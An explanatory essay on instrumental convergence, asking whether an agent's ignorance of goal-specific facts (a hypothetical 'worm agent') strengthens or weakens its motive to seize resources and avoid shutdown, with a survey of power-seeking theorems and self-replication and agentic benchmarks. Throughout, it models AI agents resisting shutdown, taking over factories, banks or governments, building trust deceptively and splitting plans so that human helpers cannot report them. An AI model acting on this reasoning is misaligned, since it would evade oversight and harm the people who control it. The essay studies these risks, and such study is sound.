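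In this simple model, free information never makes an agent worse off because, as Tarsney explains, the agent can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. When information is not free, its value limits what the agent will give up or risk to get it. The worm agent would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of being shut down to run the crude trial, because half of 0.04 is 0.02, which it could get by guessing. For the perfect trial, it would accept a risk of up to 98 per cent.

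Economists have a related idea called option value, which is the benefit of not committing oneself before one knows more. Someone waiting to hear which city her new job will be in would be wise to rent a flat and keep her savings in the bank. Similarly, the worm agent has a reason to hold money instead of building a factory that can make only one of the fifty compounds. Because it doesn't know which compound it needs, it prefers resources with many uses, such as money, computing power and influence over people. An agent that already knew the compound could spend everything on the right factory straight away.

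An agent can also use resources in place of knowledge. If its goal allowed any number of attempts, an agent with enough resources could make all fifty compounds without finding out which one the worms preferred.

The effect on the motive to avoid shutdown is less straightforward. An agent that knows the compound is more likely to succeed, so it has more to lose if someone switches it off before it acts, but it can act today. An agent that has to run two years of trials must stay in operation for that long, so its ignorance makes the motive last longer but not necessarily stronger at any one time.

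An agent can have a use for resources without having a reason to seize them. Arbital gives the example of someone who could pay $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco but could also buy one elsewhere for $400. The expensive ticket is better than no ticket, but it isn't the best way to get there. Similarly, the worm agent could break into a bank to fund an expedition, but asking a marine biologist may be a better option.

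Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that when an AI might be able to overpower people, its motive to try depends on how well it expects to do by cooperating, compared with what it would gain by winning a conflict and lose by failing. Ignorance can make cooperation more attractive, since people may have the missing knowledge or be able to get it more easily. The value of keeping its options open can also favour caution, because a failed grab for resources may lead to a shutdown that the AI can't undo.

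### A one-off goal with and without the missing knowledge

To see how these considerations combine, suppose two agents have the same final goal, to make one batch of the worms' favourite compound. Each gets a single attempt. Before the attempt, an agent may try to take control of more money and equipment. This works half the time. Otherwise, people catch the agent and shut it down for good.

If the ignorant agent acts now, it has to guess among the fifty compounds and has a 0.02 chance of success. With more resources, it could run some trials, though the worms are hard to keep alive, and its chance would rise to 0.3. The other agent knows the compound and has a 0.8 chance of making it with its current equipment. Better equipment would raise this to 0.95.

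| | Acts now | Tries to gain resources first |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant agent | 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Knowledgeable agent | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 |

The ignorant agent does more than seven times better if it goes after resources, while the knowledgeable agent does better if it leaves them alone, even though it would use them better than the ignorant agent. If these agents care only about the batch, the ignorant one is more dangerous.

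The attempt to gain resources need not have exactly a 50 per cent chance of working for the result to hold. An agent should make the attempt if the chance that it works is greater than the agent's present chance of achieving the goal divided by the agent's chance once it has the resources. This threshold is about 7 per cent (0.02 / 0.3) for the ignorant agent and about 84 per cent (0.8 / 0.95) for the knowledgeable agent. The ignorant agent should therefore make the attempt even if people stop nine out of ten such attempts.

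Help from people could deter the agent from taking the resources. Suppose a team of biologists offered to run the trials on their own ship, which gave the agent a 0.2 chance of success with no risk of shutdown. The agent would accept, since 0.2 is better than 0.15. It would now take the resources only if it had at least a two-in-three chance of getting away with them. People could do better still by telling the agent the answer, because it would then have the knowledgeable agent's 0.8 chance of success and no reason to wait.

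Allowing more than one attempt also changes the result, but does not reverse it. If a failed batch carries no penalty and leaves the later chances unchanged, both agents would try immediately and seek resources only if they failed. The knowledgeable agent would then seek resources 20 per cent of the time and the ignorant one 98 per cent.

The contrast mostly disappears if the goal always rewards more resources. Suppose there are two paperclip maximisers, and one knows so little about working with wire that it wastes nine-tenths of its steel. With their current steel, the skilled one can make a million paperclips and the wasteful one 100,000. A thousand times as much steel would let each make a thousand times as many, so both should try to get it if their chance of success is more than one in a thousand. If the wasteful one could also use the extra resources to learn to work as efficiently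 as the skilled one, its threshold would fall to one in ten thousand. It would then have the stronger motive, but both would take almost any gamble, so the difference would hardly matter.

Open-ended goals are more common than they might appear. Arbital describes an agent that only wants to keep one button pressed for as long as possible. It would build a fortress around the button and store energy for repairs, and it could always make the fortress a little stronger. Bostrom considers an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still gather matter from the rest of the universe to build computers that work out better plans for the planet. Agents like these have a motive to acquire resources regardless of how much they know about their goals.

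### Where the reply fails

In some cases, more resources would not improve the agent's chances. Suppose the worms are extinct and no trace of what they ate survives. An agent that has to choose one compound will be right with probability 0.02, however many resources it gains. If it took a 50 per cent risk of shutdown to gain resources, it would halve its chances of success without improving its guess, so it would guess straight away. An agent with a self-contradictory goal, such as having a number of apples that is both even and odd, has no reason to prefer having more resources or even being switched on.

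This protection depends on the agent being sure that the goal is hopeless. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that an undiscovered record of the worms exists, it has a reason to look for it. Looking may not be worth much risk, but an agent with no better option needs very little reason to act. Ignorance therefore adds to the motive for gaining resources only to the extent that the agent thinks resources might remove that ignorance or make up for it.

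A different problem arises when the agent doesn't know that it lacks knowledge. The ignorant agent in the example knows that it doesn't know which compound the worms prefer, and it spreads its probability over fifty answers. Another agent might be certain, wrongly, that the worms prefer glucose. It would see no value in a feeding trial, because it couldn't imagine a result that would change its plans. It would believe it had a 0.8 chance of success and immediately make a batch of glucose. It would fail at its goal, but it would be no more dangerous than the agent that knew the right answer.

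The agent can also lack the concepts it needs to recognize a gap in its knowledge. An agent that can't represent which chemical is in its tank can't ask which one the worms prefer. It has a reason to fill only the gaps it represents. Still, an agent might know from experience that its world model often leaves things out, and keep some money in reserve for surprises. It would have a weaker motive to do this than to save for a particular experiment, because it wouldn't know what to spend the money on.

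Even so, an agent that is unaware of a gap in its knowledge lacks only the extra motive that comes from ignorance. If it wanted as much of the worms' favourite compound as possible, it would still want every factory it could get, despite its mistake about glucose. The whole reply would fail only if the gap were in the agent's general knowledge. AlphaGo, for example, has no reason to resist shutdown, because nothing in its model of Go corresponds to being switched off.

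A short deadline can also defeat the reply. If the worm agent has to produce its batch by noon tomorrow, and would need months to raise money and run trials, it may as well guess now. Impatience has the same effect, and Bostrom notes that an agent that heavily discounts the future may not find it worthwhile to develop new technology. Suppose that each month of delay takes 10 per cent off the value of success. The ignorant agent would then spend up to 19 months on the route through resources, after which its 0.15 chance of success would be worth less than an immediate 0.02 chance.

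Deadlines do not always make an agent safe. Some resources, such as a second ship or a bank of computers, save time, although they cannot speed up the worms' eating. An agent with a deadline also has a reason to avoid being switched off before then. Bostrom shows that impatience need not stop an agent from expanding once expansion takes few resources. If the agent would both send another space probe and gain resources from it far in the future, it discounts what it would spend and what it would gain by roughly the same amount, so the probe can still be worth sending.

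The last kind of exception is a goal that an agent can easily satisfy. Shulman suggests that, if people can't make reliably safe AI systems, they could reduce the risk by building ones whose demands for resources are easy to meet. An agent that already has a 99 per cent chance of getting all it wants would be foolish to start a fight it might lose. Tarsney likewise expects even near-absolute power to be less tempting to agents whose prospects are already very good. An easily satisfied goal offers less protection when gaining resources carries no risk, as with the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

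Missing knowledge can undo this protection by making a small goal expensive. A batch of a known compound might cost a few hundred pounds, while a batch of an unknown one might require an expedition, a laboratory and several years of trials. How much this matters depends on how particular the goal is. Tarsney distinguishes agents that are easy to please, which find most outcomes nearly as good as possible, from agents that are hard to please, which find most outcomes nearly as bad as possible. An agent that would be content with any food the worms could digest might not need to know much about them, but one that will accept only their favourite is hard to please, and this kind of goal creates a large need for specific knowledge.

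### Three routes to catastrophe

The reply's first premise, that the harm comes from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, fits only two of the three routes to catastrophe that Tarsney distinguishes.

People might lose control of their future to the AI, which could be a catastrophe whatever the AI did next. Its ignorance of facts specific to its goal offers little protection against this, because an agent can take over companies, computers and governments without knowing what the worms eat. If it knows of a gap in its knowledge, it may have to keep control of them for longer to fill it.

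An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings and are so deferential that any one of them could change the order just by asking. Each has complete power over the pizza without having taken any from the others. An AI that rented a ship at the market price would also gain something useful harmlessly. The danger comes when people are unwilling to let the AI have what it wants, or want to be able to stop it. Whether that happens depends more on how much the AI needs, and from whom, than on which facts it is missing.

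The means that an agent uses could also be catastrophic. At the extreme, it might kill or enslave people so that they could never threaten its power. It would need to know a great deal about people and weapons, but almost nothing about its final goal. A one-off goal would not make this much safer, because the agent might kill people to gain power before it made its single batch and had no further use for that power.

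On the third route, the AI achieves a ruinous final goal, and the difficulty of acquiring goal-specific knowledge can delay or prevent this. An agent that wanted to turn the solar system into the worms' favourite compound could not carry out its plan until it had identified the compound. If that information had been lost when the worms died, the agent might never be able to.

This protects people only to the extent that the agent does no serious harm along the other two routes first. It matters most for an agent that already has the resources to bring about a ruinous goal, since the missing knowledge may be the only thing stopping it. If an agent has to gain power first, a gap only delays the outcome when the agent knows about it and can fill it, because its new resources will help it do the research. An agent that doesn't know about the gap might not be delayed at all. If it wrongly believed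 that the worms preferred glucose, it would fail to achieve its goal, but it could still turn the solar system into glucose.

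## Mathematical and philosophical tests of whether subgoals are independent of final goals

The reply from general knowledge depends on the claim that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any final goal. One way to test this claim is to describe a choice that an agent might face and work out which option is best for each final goal it could have. If the same option is best for most goals, an observer can predict the agent's subgoals without knowing its final goal. Otherwise, the observer needs to know something about the goal, and an agent that lacks facts about its own goal may not know which resources to get.

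### Counting rewards in a small graph

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. The reward function represents the final goal.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or walk to a junction, where it chooses room A or room B and stays there forever. It aims to maximize its average reward over the long run, so only its end state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three end states.

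| Off | Room A | Room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Junction |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Junction |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Junction |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Junction |

The junction is the better choice in four of the six permutations, and it would be for any three different rewards. If Off is the best state, swapping the rewards of Off and room A makes room A the best state, so the agent should go to the junction. Each permutation in which Off is best is therefore paired with one in which the junction is the better choice, and the junction is also the better choice whenever room B is best.

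Turner and colleagues prove a general version for two branches that lead to separate sets of end states. If relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one, then, whatever the rewards, at least as many permutations favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. With 100 rooms instead of two, Off would be the best state in only one permutation in 101. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other end states within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

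The result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare Off with the junction itself, and neither would have an advantage.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the fraction of its value, between 0 and 1, that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. V* is the total reward, discounted by γ, that the agent would collect from s onwards by acting optimally. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over a range of possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step.

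If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of Off is 1/2, the average of one random number. The power of the junction is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With n rooms, the junction's power would be n/(n + 1).

The same figure is also a state's value to an agent that doesn't yet know its reward function but will learn it on arrival. Such an agent would always go to the junction, because 2/3 is more than 1/2, whereas an agent that already knows its rewards goes there only two times in three. The worm agent resembles the agent that has yet to learn its rewards, if it will eventually learn from its feeding trials which compound to make. If it will never find out, either room is worth 1/2 to it, the same as Off, so it has no reason to prefer the junction.

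### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem covers agents that can see which state they are in and always act optimally. An agent can't be sure of acting optimally unless it knows how all its actions work. Turner and colleagues point out that assuming optimal action can give odd results. For example, there is a policy under which a person picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that she has the power to win the lottery.

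They also show that ignorance can change which state gives an agent more power. Suppose that going left leads to a place with two exits, both easy to find, and going right leads to a place with three, two of which open only if the agent takes one particular action out of an astronomical number. An agent that knew everything would have power 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that had explored at random would almost certainly know of only one exit on the right, so its power there would be 1/2 and it would do better to go left.

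This matters for the reply from general knowledge. A chemistry laboratory might give an agent enormous power, but very little if it didn't understand chemistry. An agent without that knowledge would still seek power, but through resources it knew how to use, such as money. The reply still holds as long as some resources that are useful to almost any agent would also give it enough power to threaten people.

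Gaining more power is not always worth taking a longer route. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The state with more power gives access to three end states, including the two that the other state offers. But moving towards it is best for only a third of reward functions, because an agent that prefers one of the two shared end states can get there more directly through the other state.

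The theorem also gives every permutation the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and only conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Most later power-seeking theorems, including those of Turner and Tadepalli (2022) and Krakovna and Kramár (2023), build on this model. Tarsney thinks this work is valuable but assumes too much about both goals and environments. For example, it assumes that an agent adds up rewards over time, but not every goal requires this.

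### Power as a menu of lotteries

Tarsney instead places the agent in a decision tree, with points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and a finite set of final outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. At any position in the tree, the agent therefore has a set of lotteries to choose from, and it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

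The observer knows almost nothing about the agent's utility function, so Tarsney draws it at random, subject to three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must produce an equally likely function. No range of utility functions may have zero probability. And the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes, since it would then have no goals.

He then asks how a random agent would choose between positions X and Y, and tries four definitions of what it means for X to give more power.

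| X gives more power than Y if... | A random agent is... |
|---|---|
| X's menu has everything on Y's menu and something extra | More likely to choose X than Y |
| X's menu extends beyond Y's in every direction | Certain to choose X |
| After some relabelling of outcomes, X's menu has everything on Y's and something extra | At least as likely to choose X as Y |
| After some relabelling of outcomes, X's menu extends beyond Y's in every direction | More likely to choose X than Y |

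To see what "in every direction" means, suppose there are three compounds. A small laboratory can choose any one of them and make it with probability 0.5, with a 0.25 probability of making each of the others instead. For a large laboratory, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.15. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the compounds does better with the large laboratory, because it can shift probability from a compound it likes less to one it likes more. An agent that wanted only one of the compounds would swap the small laboratory for the large one even at a risk of up to about 29 per cent (1 − 0.5/0.7) of ending up with nothing.

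Survival fits the simplest definition, if we idealise a little. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, which leads to much the same lottery as its destruction would, and it usually has other options too.

Relabelling allows more comparisons but weakens the results, because the extra options may be useless. Suppose position Y offers one lottery, with a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Position X offers a choice between two lotteries, both with a 1/6 chance of C. The first gives A a 1/3 chance and B a 1/2 chance, and the second gives A 1/6 and B 2/3. X has more options, but agents that prefer A to B will choose Y and agents that prefer B to A will choose X, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either position.

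### Two devices that neither definition nor agent can rank

Many pairs of positions remain unranked under all four definitions. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable. If an observer knows only Tarsney's three conditions, no ranking of every possible position can correctly predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof relies on a choice like this one. A machine is about to make one of four compounds at random. The agent can buy a filter, which rules out one compound the agent chooses and gives each of the others a 1/3 chance. Or it can buy a booster, which raises one compound's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each.

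| Chance of an acceptable compound | Filter | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that accepts any compound except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that accepts only one compound | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants the filter and a demanding one wants the booster, so an observer who doesn't know how demanding the agent is can't tell which device it will buy.

The agent may not know either. Suppose its final goal is to make something the worms will eat, and it thinks they are equally likely to eat three of the four compounds or only one. It must buy a device today, but it will get the results of its feeding trials only later, before the machine runs. The filter and the booster each give it a 2/3 chance of success. If it already had the results, it could buy the right device, and its average chance of success would be 3/4.

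This limits the reply from general knowledge. An agent could know everything about machines and markets and still not know which of two devices to buy, because that depends on a fact about worms. But if it could keep enough money to buy either device after the trials, it would have the full 3/4 chance.

Waiting is rarely so easy in practice. The price of the booster might double while the agent waits, or the only seller might go out of business. As Tarsney notes, most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open. An agent that has to commit early will sometimes get the wrong equipment, and the more specialized its resources are, the more its ignorance will limit it.

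### Why near-absolute power is different

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has every possible lottery on its menu, so no other position can be better for it. An agent that fully controlled the machine would have no use for a filter or a booster, because it could choose the compound directly.

Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, though it can be slightly worse than some more limited option. Suppose an agent could give any compound a probability of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. The chance of success for the agent that accepts only one compound would rise from 1/2 with the booster to 0.97. The agent that accepts all but one would have a 0.99 chance, slightly less than the certainty it gets from the filter.

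Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will predict more about AI agents if they have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and trying to is often dangerous.

If the worm agent controlled every factory, it could make any of the four compounds. But it could not reliably achieve its goal unless it could find out which one the worms preferred.

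### Agents with randomly chosen desires

Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, whereas Gallow's can care about anything, including what they do along the way. For example, an agent that calculates the digits of pi might hate to stop calculating in order to collect more computers. Gallow assigns each possible world a random value, independently of the others. Every world's value has the same average and is equally likely to fall above or below it.

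On these assumptions, random desires are equally likely to favour either of two complete plans, even if one of them involves acquiring a planet's worth of computers. Any set of desires that favours the computers has an equally likely opposite that favours the other plan. In the opposite set, each world's value is the same distance from the average but on the other side.

This is consistent with the result about the junction. In that example there are three complete plans: switch off, go to room A, or go to room B. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, but two of the three plans go through the junction. Gallow gives a similar example in which an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and it can have only one, nine of its ten plans begin with waiting.

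So Gallow does find a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, and another towards options that leave less to chance. For example, an agent might have to choose between one act with a certain result and two acts that each depend on a coin toss. If the values of all the results come from the same bell curve, the agent will choose the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent. It chooses the coin-toss acts less often because averaging two results makes extremely good values less likely, as well as extremely bad ones.

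He finds a bias towards preserving desires for a related reason. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose freely between A and B, or change them so that it will choose A. It has two possible worlds to choose from if it keeps its desires and one if it changes them. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes this subgoal too, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

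None of these biases is a general drive to survive or gather resources. Gallow imagines an agent that can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and that faces the same choice again each time it survives. Most of its plans begin with a round of roulette, so a bias towards having more choices can lead it to risk its life. The biases can also conflict. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow said a move that opens up more plans may also leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a case a commenter had described.

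This model's weak point is its assumption that the value an agent places on one world is independent of the value it places on any other. Such an agent might love a world with 1,000 paperclips, hate one with 1,001 and be indifferent to one with 1,002. It would have little use for extra steel, because making more paperclips would not reliably give it more of what it wanted. The goals in the catastrophe argument are much more orderly. An agent that always prefers more paperclips, or more of some compound, will benefit from anything that increases production.

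Gallow invites critics who dislike his way of choosing desires to propose a better one. That is fair, because anyone who assumes orderly goals is assuming something about final goals. But the assumption is modest, because an observer only has to know that the agent wants to produce a lot of something, not what that thing is. The worm agent can know this much about its own goal before it runs any trials.

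### What it means to promote a goal

As Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank illustrates, an agent may not pursue everything it would find useful. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Things such as power would help with a wide range of final goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

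Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a problem for the claim that power would help. On one common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose a job applicant will certainly get the job if she writes to either the head of department or the dean, and will certainly be rejected if she writes to the president. If she didn't write to the head, she would write to the dean. Writing to the head guarantees her the job, but it doesn't make success more likely than it would otherwise have been.

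Sharadin solves this by always naming the alternative an action is compared with. Writing to the head promotes her goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean.

The same rule applies to resources. Seeking extreme amounts promotes almost any goal better than seeking none, but few agents will face only those two options. Seeking extreme rather than moderate amounts would be more worrying, but many goals don't call for it. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Even if an agent could always use more resources, trying to get extreme amounts is harder than trying to get moderate ones, and failure can be much worse.

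Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept this rule and argue about the comparison. A million dollars might make the buyer very slightly more certain to get the gum, because they could pay someone to search other shops if the first had run out. For a paperclip maximiser, the possible gain is so large that trying could be worthwhile even with a small chance of success. But the comparison depends on the goal, the odds and what else the agent could do, so it can't support a claim about almost every goal in almost every situation.

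How much an agent should seek can also depend on goal-specific facts. The worm agent can tell that it needs enough to continue its trials, but it can't work out the exact amount until it knows whether the compound is cheap or expensive to make.

Sharadin considers another view, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach would promote its goal by counting one more grain, but not by acquiring a data centre. Buying a train ticket to Paris wouldn't promote the goal of being in Paris either, so the view seems to leave out preparation altogether. Sharadin acknowledges that its supporters usually combine it with some version of the probability-based view, which brings back the question of alternatives.

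### How far an agent would go

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues mostly support a different claim from the one the catastrophe argument needs. Resistance to shutdown makes an agent that is already trying to disempower people harder to stop, but it doesn't show that an agent would try to disempower them in the first place.

He also uses their counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the Off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and there are still two rooms, an agent's favourite state will be in Dreamland in 98 per cent of permutations, so people could apparently make most agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland.

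Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting, but points out that this reply undermines the original argument. If 98 states can matter no more than one, the number of states on each branch is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

A better defence is that the worm agent would avoid Dreamland because all 98 states there are equally useless for making the compound, and it would avoid Off for the same reason. Predicting this requires knowing that the final goal concerns things outside Dreamland, but nobody, including the agent, needs to know which compound the worms prefer.

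Thorstad also objects that permutations are weak evidence of how an agent is likely to turn out. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers describes a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Training may likewise make some goals much more likely than others, and he thinks language models' grasp of morality is a reason for optimism.

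Turner and colleagues could agree, since they don't present their count as a forecast of what designers will build. That forecast has to come from evidence about training, and even an uncertain one can matter. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

The last of Thorstad's three claims concerns how far agents would go. An agent that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. To go that far, an agent would have to care much too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that it would disempower them to get it.

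A single-minded paperclip maximiser meets this description because it gives no weight to people. So does the worm agent if the compound is its only final goal. Tarsney allows that an agent might instead have a strong aversion to seeking power, which could stop it from doing so even when power would help. An observer who knew nothing about the agent would have no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction, but people who train an agent can try to give it the aversion.

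The worm agent may be able to take over a factory using only general knowledge. Whether it is willing to depends on what else it cares about, and not knowing what worms eat doesn't make it care about the factory's owners.

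## Whether gaining resources and avoiding shutdown really take only general knowledge

Knowledge can help with almost any final goal and still be hard to get. Anyone who wanted to take over a factory would have to understand contracts, payrolls, computer security and the people who run it. None of that is about worms or paperclips, but lawyers, accountants and security engineers each spend years learning their part of it.

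### Useful for many goals, but not always cheap

| Knowledge | Final goals it helps with | Difficulty of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| How to keep accounts | Nearly all | Low, because textbooks explain it |
| Who can approve a large payment at a particular bank | Nearly all | High, because few people know |
| The standard sizes of paperclips | Few | Low, because catalogues list them |
| Which compound the worms prefer | Few | High, because nobody knows |

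Computing, finance, law and persuasion are specialised fields, but each is useful for many goals, so the cost of learning it can be spread across them. Suppose that teaching an AI company law costs £1 million and helps with 10,000 of its customers' goals, which is £100 per goal. If feeding trials cost £50,000 and serve only the worm goal, they cost a twentieth as much in total but 500 times as much per goal.

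The cost is shared only if someone has a reason to pay all of it, as a company does when it sells one assistant to many kinds of customer. An agent that had to learn company law from scratch just to make worm food would bear the full million itself. So if an AI with a strange final goal knows a lot about law and money, it is probably because its makers wanted to sell it to people with ordinary goals.

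The bank is a harder case. Knowing who can approve a payment there would help with any goal that takes money, so it counts as general knowledge in the sense that matters here. But it is useless at other banks, and the AI's developers had no reason to teach it.

### What nobody has written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning is not feasible because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people throughout the economy. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from this problem. Some of the scattered knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily put it into words. A manager may know which colleague's objections to take seriously without being able to say how she knows.

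Robin Hanson, another economist, has long doubted that a single AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the scenario he rejects, in which an AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and then discover one big improvement in the AI's architecture. When Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated this in 2008, Hanson argued that a mind's abilities come mostly from the many particular things it knows and much less from its architecture. If so, no single discovery would supply everything an agent needs to know to take over an economy.

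In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings, even though AI researchers might think they can already reproduce its core abilities. Running a company also involves many small tasks, such as chasing late deliveries, calming angry customers and noticing odd invoices. None of these is very difficult, but a company that keeps failing at a few of them may not last long.

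In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates inventing an AI method from building products with it and from the spread of those products. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. In their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations usually let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. On this view, being clever isn't enough for a system to gain power, because people first have to give it access.

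This protects people better against incompetent systems than against misaligned ones. A misaligned agent that understood how organisations come to trust a system would have a reason to do small jobs well until it got larger ones.

The objection from tacit knowledge challenges the premise that agents will pursue convergent subgoals competently, because broad book knowledge may not be enough. But the objection applies whatever the agent's final goal is. A paperclip maximiser and the worm agent would take equally long to learn how the same bank works, so the objection doesn't show that an agent's final goal affects how well it can gain power.

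How serious this is depends on how much the agent is trying to control. An agent that only wants to keep one computer running has to learn the routines of one building. One that wants to control a country's ports has to learn how hundreds of firms and government offices work, and may have to relearn this when staff change.

### Looking things up, experimenting and hiring

An agent can look up what it doesn't know if people have written it down, and this may come to include much that is now tacit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that powerful AI can codify local knowledge that was previously tacit and impossible to separate from the people who held it. For example, a firm might copy its best salespeople's skill by training an AI on recordings of them at work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are interested in how this changes who should control decisions in firms and in society, but the same change would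 also make local knowledge easier for a misaligned agent to get.

Laboratory work has long been a standard example of tacit skill, since written instructions often leave out what experienced scientists do by habit. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that AI can supply some of this missing knowledge. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. The institute also found that novices with an AI model could succeed at hard, practical laboratory tasks.

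Experiments can reveal facts that nobody has recorded, but some experiments alert people. An agent could make a suspicious payment to find out how a company responds, and the company might then investigate who made it.

An agent can hire people instead of learning their skills. A supermarket chain that opens shops in a new country employs local managers who already know the suppliers and customers. The worm agent could likewise employ a ship's captain without learning to sail. It would need money and a way to tell good captains from bad ones, and both are general requirements.

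Employees can also refuse or report what they are asked to do. If a plan needs the help of 20 people and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting the authorities, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Relying on people restricts an agent mainly when it wants something they would object to. An honest expedition to study worms, for example, gives them little to report. The restriction is weaker if the agent can use other AI systems instead, or if each person sees only a harmless part of the plan.

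### Tests of whether AI systems can get resources

*RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025) tested five models on 86 tasks that measure the abilities an AI would need to copy itself without human help. These abilities include obtaining money, computing power and its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and setting up lasting copies on other computers. The models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

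The identity checks are a small example of the institutional obstacles raised in the tacit-knowledge objection. A model with full knowledge of a bank's requirements may still be unable to meet them because it has no legal identity, though more knowledge might help it find a way round the check.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes later results on simplified versions of self-replication, in which an AI spreads across computers by itself. The success rate rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The tasks leave out some obstacles that real companies and defenders would create, so these rates do not estimate how often a real attempt would succeed. The rapid improvement is still evidence against the view that these skills will remain out of reach.

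Paid work is a more ordinary way to gain resources. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects from fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as what a professional had delivered. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

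An agent that can do two-fifths of such projects to a professional standard has a way to pay for ships and laboratories, whatever its final goal. It also has knowledge from many specialised fields, so developers are evidently willing to pay for one system to learn them all.

The index is weaker evidence about local knowledge, because each project came with a written brief and the necessary files. The agent did not have to find the client, negotiate a fee or work out from vague messages what the client wanted, all of which freelancers have to do.

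### Whether the same subgoals appear under different goals

An agent may know how to gain resources without using that knowledge. According to the reply from general knowledge, agents with many different goals will take resources or avoid shutdown when doing so helps them achieve those goals.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten AI models seven office jobs on a simulated computer system. In one, the agent had to keep a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. In others, it had to preserve a partly trained AI model before a cost-saving shutdown, or finish some analyses before its machine was taken away. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team without approval or disabling the shutdown controls.

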